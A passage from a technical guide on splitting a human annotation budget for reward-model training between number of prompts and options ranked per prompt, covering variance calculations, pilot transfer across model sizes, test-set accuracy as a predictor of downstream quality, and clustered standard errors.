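A reward model's raw scores overstate the between-prompt variance, just as raw grades do, so the buyer shouldn't estimate it from them. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts at their median length and compared the average scores of the responses in each half. All 17 released reward models scored the responses to longer prompts lower, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be due to chance.

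### Dividing 1,000 hours

The budget is 3.6 million seconds. Two options take 60 + 2 × 45 = 150 seconds per prompt, so the budget covers 24,000 prompts. The last three columns of the table show the error variance V(K) for full rankings, relative to its value at the best K in that column.

| Options | Prompts | Effective comparisons | Between-prompt variance four times within | Variances equal | Between-prompt variance a quarter of within |
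|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 18,462 | 43,100 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 57,500 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 12,632 | 68,600 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 7,742 | 95,600 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 1.26 |

For equal variances, set both to 1. The variance per prompt times the seconds per prompt is then

$$K=2:\ \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{1}\right) \times 150 = 300$$

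$$K=3:\ \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2.33}\right) \times 195 = 279$$

$$K=4:\ \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3.83}\right) \times 240 = 303$$

Three options per prompt give the lowest figure. In the same calculation, two options are best if the between-prompt variance is four times the within-prompt variance, and four are best if it is a quarter of the within-prompt variance. Nine options are never best, although they provide the most effective comparisons.

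Small departures from the best number of options per prompt raise the error variance only slightly. With equal variances, two, three and four options give error variances within 10% of one another. When most of the variance lies within prompts, three to six options all give error variances within 10% of the best. Error variance is inversely proportional to the budget, so a split with 1.08 times the lowest error variance would need 1,080 hours to match what the best split achieves in 1,000.

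Three options per prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for a buyer who can't run a pilot. Across these cases, its variance is at most 15% higher than that of the best choice, compared with 53% for two options and 36% for four. This applies only to full rankings. If annotators just name the best response, two options are best in all three cases.

If only 12,000 suitable prompts exist, the budget allows 300 seconds for each, which is enough to rank five options.

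### If longer lists are noisier or slower

The table applies to annotators who are as careful with nine responses as with two. Suppose instead that the within-prompt variance rises by 25% of its two-option level for each option after the second, so that it is 1.5 times as high with four options and 2.75 times as high with nine. When the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are equal, two and three options then perform almost identically. When the between-prompt variance is a quarter of the within-prompt variance, three and four options perform almost identically, and nine options have a 17% higher error variance than pairs instead of an 18% lower one.

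The buyer can check for a large rise in noise by comparing the fitted weight from the pilot's 300 direct pairs with the weight from the longer rankings of the same prompts. Noisier choices make the annotators' preferences look weaker, so the rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas are smaller. If the noise variance is 1.5 times as high, the fitted weight falls by about 18%. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the weight from 300 pairs has a standard error of about 13%, so the pilot would probably reveal a doubling of the noise but could easily miss a 25% rise.

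Slower work has a similar effect. If rereading raises the time for four options from 240 seconds to 300, the budget covers 12,000 prompts instead of 15,000. Three options would then be better even in the case that favoured four, provided three still took 195 seconds.

### Whether a pilot on a small model transfers

Small models are cheaper to train, but a larger one might need a different split. The nearest large experiment tests a different kind of split, between example answers for supervised fine-tuning and data for the preference or reinforcement learning that follows. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. They gave 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each budget to fine-tuning and recorded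 every share that scored within a chosen tolerance of the best.

With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable shares spanned 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The exact best share didn't always carry over from small models to large ones, but the acceptable range usually did. The range tended to widen as models grew. Wang and colleagues caution that this widening can result from how they define the range, since 10% of a higher score allows a larger absolute loss.

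The recommended pilot is to try the five shares on the smallest model and take the middle of the acceptable range. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this choice was acceptable for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and in 97.1% at a 10% tolerance. The acceptable ranges are so wide that many other moderate shares would probably have passed too.

The study makes it more plausible that the split between prompts and options also has a broad optimum, as V(K) predicts, but it did not test that split. Its procedure saves computing but not annotation, because the small model trains on the full target budget, which is impossible for a buyer who hasn't bought the labels yet. Wang and colleagues left budgets below 5,000 examples out of their scaling analysis because the results were noisy, and a pilot of 300 prompts is far smaller.

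Their cost figures suggest that a buyer has little reason to run the pilot on a smaller reward model than the one planned. They estimate that preference training for an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for a human annotation. Even 1,000 training runs would cost only about 30 cents per example.

If the pilot can only use a small model, the annotators' times and most of their noise will still apply to a larger one, but the between-prompt variance may not. A larger model may predict more of that variance from the prompt itself, so the pilot could suggest too few options per prompt.

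Song and colleagues found that four options per prompt beat two for both of their models when the number of labelled responses was fixed, but only for the larger model when the number of separate comparisons was fixed. The models came from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

### How well test accuracy predicts the final model

A test set needs its own split between prompts and options, and the best split for testing may differ from the best one for training. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined how well accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with that reward model.

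They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The researchers then optimised a language model against each substitute, using either best-of-n sampling with 1,280 responses or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured regret, the improvement lost by optimising against the substitute instead of the gold model. In practice, they divided the gain in gold score from using the substitute by the gain from using the gold model.

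The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. The PPO figure is uncertain, because a later set of runs with the same reward models and no penalty for moving away from the original model gave 0.48.

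Wen and colleagues then varied the number of responses per prompt in the test while keeping the prompts fixed. Going from two responses to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These are small gains for two and a half times as many labelled responses. The benchmark's own pairs had produced a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, so which responses the test contains may matter more than how many.

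For a fixed total number of labelled responses, accuracy generally predicted regret better when the test set had more responses per prompt rather than more prompts. The advantage shrank as the test set grew, possibly because accuracy can predict regret only up to a point. Above about 5,500 labelled responses, enlarging the test set made little difference.

They also fixed the number of pairwise comparisons, which is a stricter test of extra options. A sorting algorithm chose the comparisons, and a simulated annotator answered with Bradley-Terry noise, picking the better response 88% of the time when the gold rewards differed by 1. More options still helped best-of-n sampling, but on small budgets the benefit quickly diminished as the number of options grew. More options gave no significant advantage for PPO.

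Random label reversals are a simple kind of error, but real reward models also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long answers. In an experiment closer to a buyer's situation, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data. They found that accuracy predicted regret much less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest this was because the reward models were too alike. Two reward models trained on competing splits may be just as hard to tell apart.

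*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger relationship using 113 reward models with a wide range of ability. Its test has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n performance on seven other benchmarks. In PPO experiments with 17 reward models, however, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. A better split could therefore raise test accuracy without visibly improving a model trained with PPO.

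Both studies also show that the test prompts should resemble those in use. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with regret on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated with it at only 0.24 to 0.34. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results fell significantly when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Results fell even more when the reward model and the language model started from different models.

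### Keeping prompts separate and clustering the errors

A buyer should divide training and test data by prompt, never by pair. If an annotator ranks response A above B and B above C, three pairs enter the dataset. A random division might put A over B and B over C in the training set and A over C in the test set. The reward model could get the test pair right by memorizing the other two. Reworded copies of a prompt should go in the same set as the original. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* follows this rule by keeping 1,000 prompts out of the labelling pool.

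The standard error must also allow for several pairs from one prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same clustered test:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i}(d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

Here N is the total number of pairs and c is a prompt. For pair i on that prompt, d is 1 if only the first reward model is right, -1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. The inner sum adds up a prompt's pairs before squaring, so the formula fully accounts for errors that recur across a prompt. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44.

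Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs, and its results on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Ranking four options for each of 500 test prompts gives 3,000 pairs. The standard error of the model's accuracy is 0.84 percentage points if the pairs are treated as independent, but 1.32 if they are clustered by prompt. A buyer who ignored the clustering might conclude that one split is better than another when the difference is due to chance.

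The same assumptions apply to dividing the test budget. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two reward models at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 0.71 points for the difference. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this takes about 4,100 prompts with two options (172 hours at the planned speeds) or 1,700 with four (114 hours). Using two options takes less time than using four if the correlation between results on one prompt is above 0.55.

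With 60 hours for the pilot and 114 for the test, 826 hours remain for training data, which is enough to annotate about 15,200 prompts with three options each instead of 18,462. The best K stays the same.

A buyer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can skip most of the test labels, because pairs on which both models agree add nothing to the difference in accuracy. In this example the models would disagree on about 21% of pairs, so the buyer could score 4,100 unlabelled pairs with both models and have people judge only the roughly 860 disagreements. That takes 36 hours instead of 172. It gives an unbiased estimate of the difference but doesn't measure either model's overall accuracy.

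*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs on which two reward models differ most. This ranks models efficiently, but the size of the difference on these extreme pairs is a poor estimate of the difference on ordinary ones.

For a small group of prompts, such as 30 test prompts from accountants, the usual interval of about two standard errors on either side can be misleading, even if the standard errors are clustered. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For larger tests, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors. When its developers re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

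Annotators are another source of shared error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, which resamples annotators as well as items, found higher p-values when it accounted for how individual annotators behave. This analysis needs a record of who gave each label, which public datasets often omit.

A buyer can also use pilot data to decide how many people should judge each test item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulates raters and two competing models to estimate how many items and ratings are needed before more are collected. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes gave more reproducible results, though a simple test of which response most people prefer usually needs far fewer.

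### Signs of a bad split

Some problems become visible only after training. The table lists four signs and the change each one suggests.

| Sign | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much higher on new responses to training prompts than on unseen prompts | Too few prompts, or too narrow a range | More prompts with fewer options |
| Removing the last option from every training ranking barely changes accuracy | The extra option adds little information | Fewer options, or more varied responses |
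| People agree less about the same pair when it appears in a longer list | Fatigue or hurried reading | Shorter lists |
| Accuracy is low on both training and unseen prompts, and rises when options are added | Noisy labels | More options or repeated judgements |

To measure the gap between seen and unseen prompts, the buyer needs responses the reward model hasn't trained on, because testing on the training responses would measure memory. The pilot's rankings can supply them if the model trains on three of the six responses to each seen prompt and is tested on the other three. With 300 seen and 300 unseen prompts, and the same assumptions as before, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

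A large gap can also come from training for too long or from shuffling the derived pairs, as happened with InstructGPT. The buyer can retrain on half the prompts to check. If the gap is much wider with half the prompts, buying more prompts should narrow it further. If it hardly changes, the training method is a more likely cause.

If extra options per prompt don't improve accuracy and the reward model was trained only on the best and worst responses, the buyer should try training on all the derived pairs or with the Plackett-Luce loss before switching to fewer options. If accuracy still doesn't improve, reading the responses will often show whether the extra ones are near-copies.

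A drop in agreement is meaningful only if annotators are judging the same pair. The buyer can take pairs that annotators ranked within long and short lists and show each pair alone to new annotators. If agreement is lower only for the long lists, shortening them is likely to help. If it is equally low for both, the responses are probably too close in quality, and a shorter list won't make them easier to judge.
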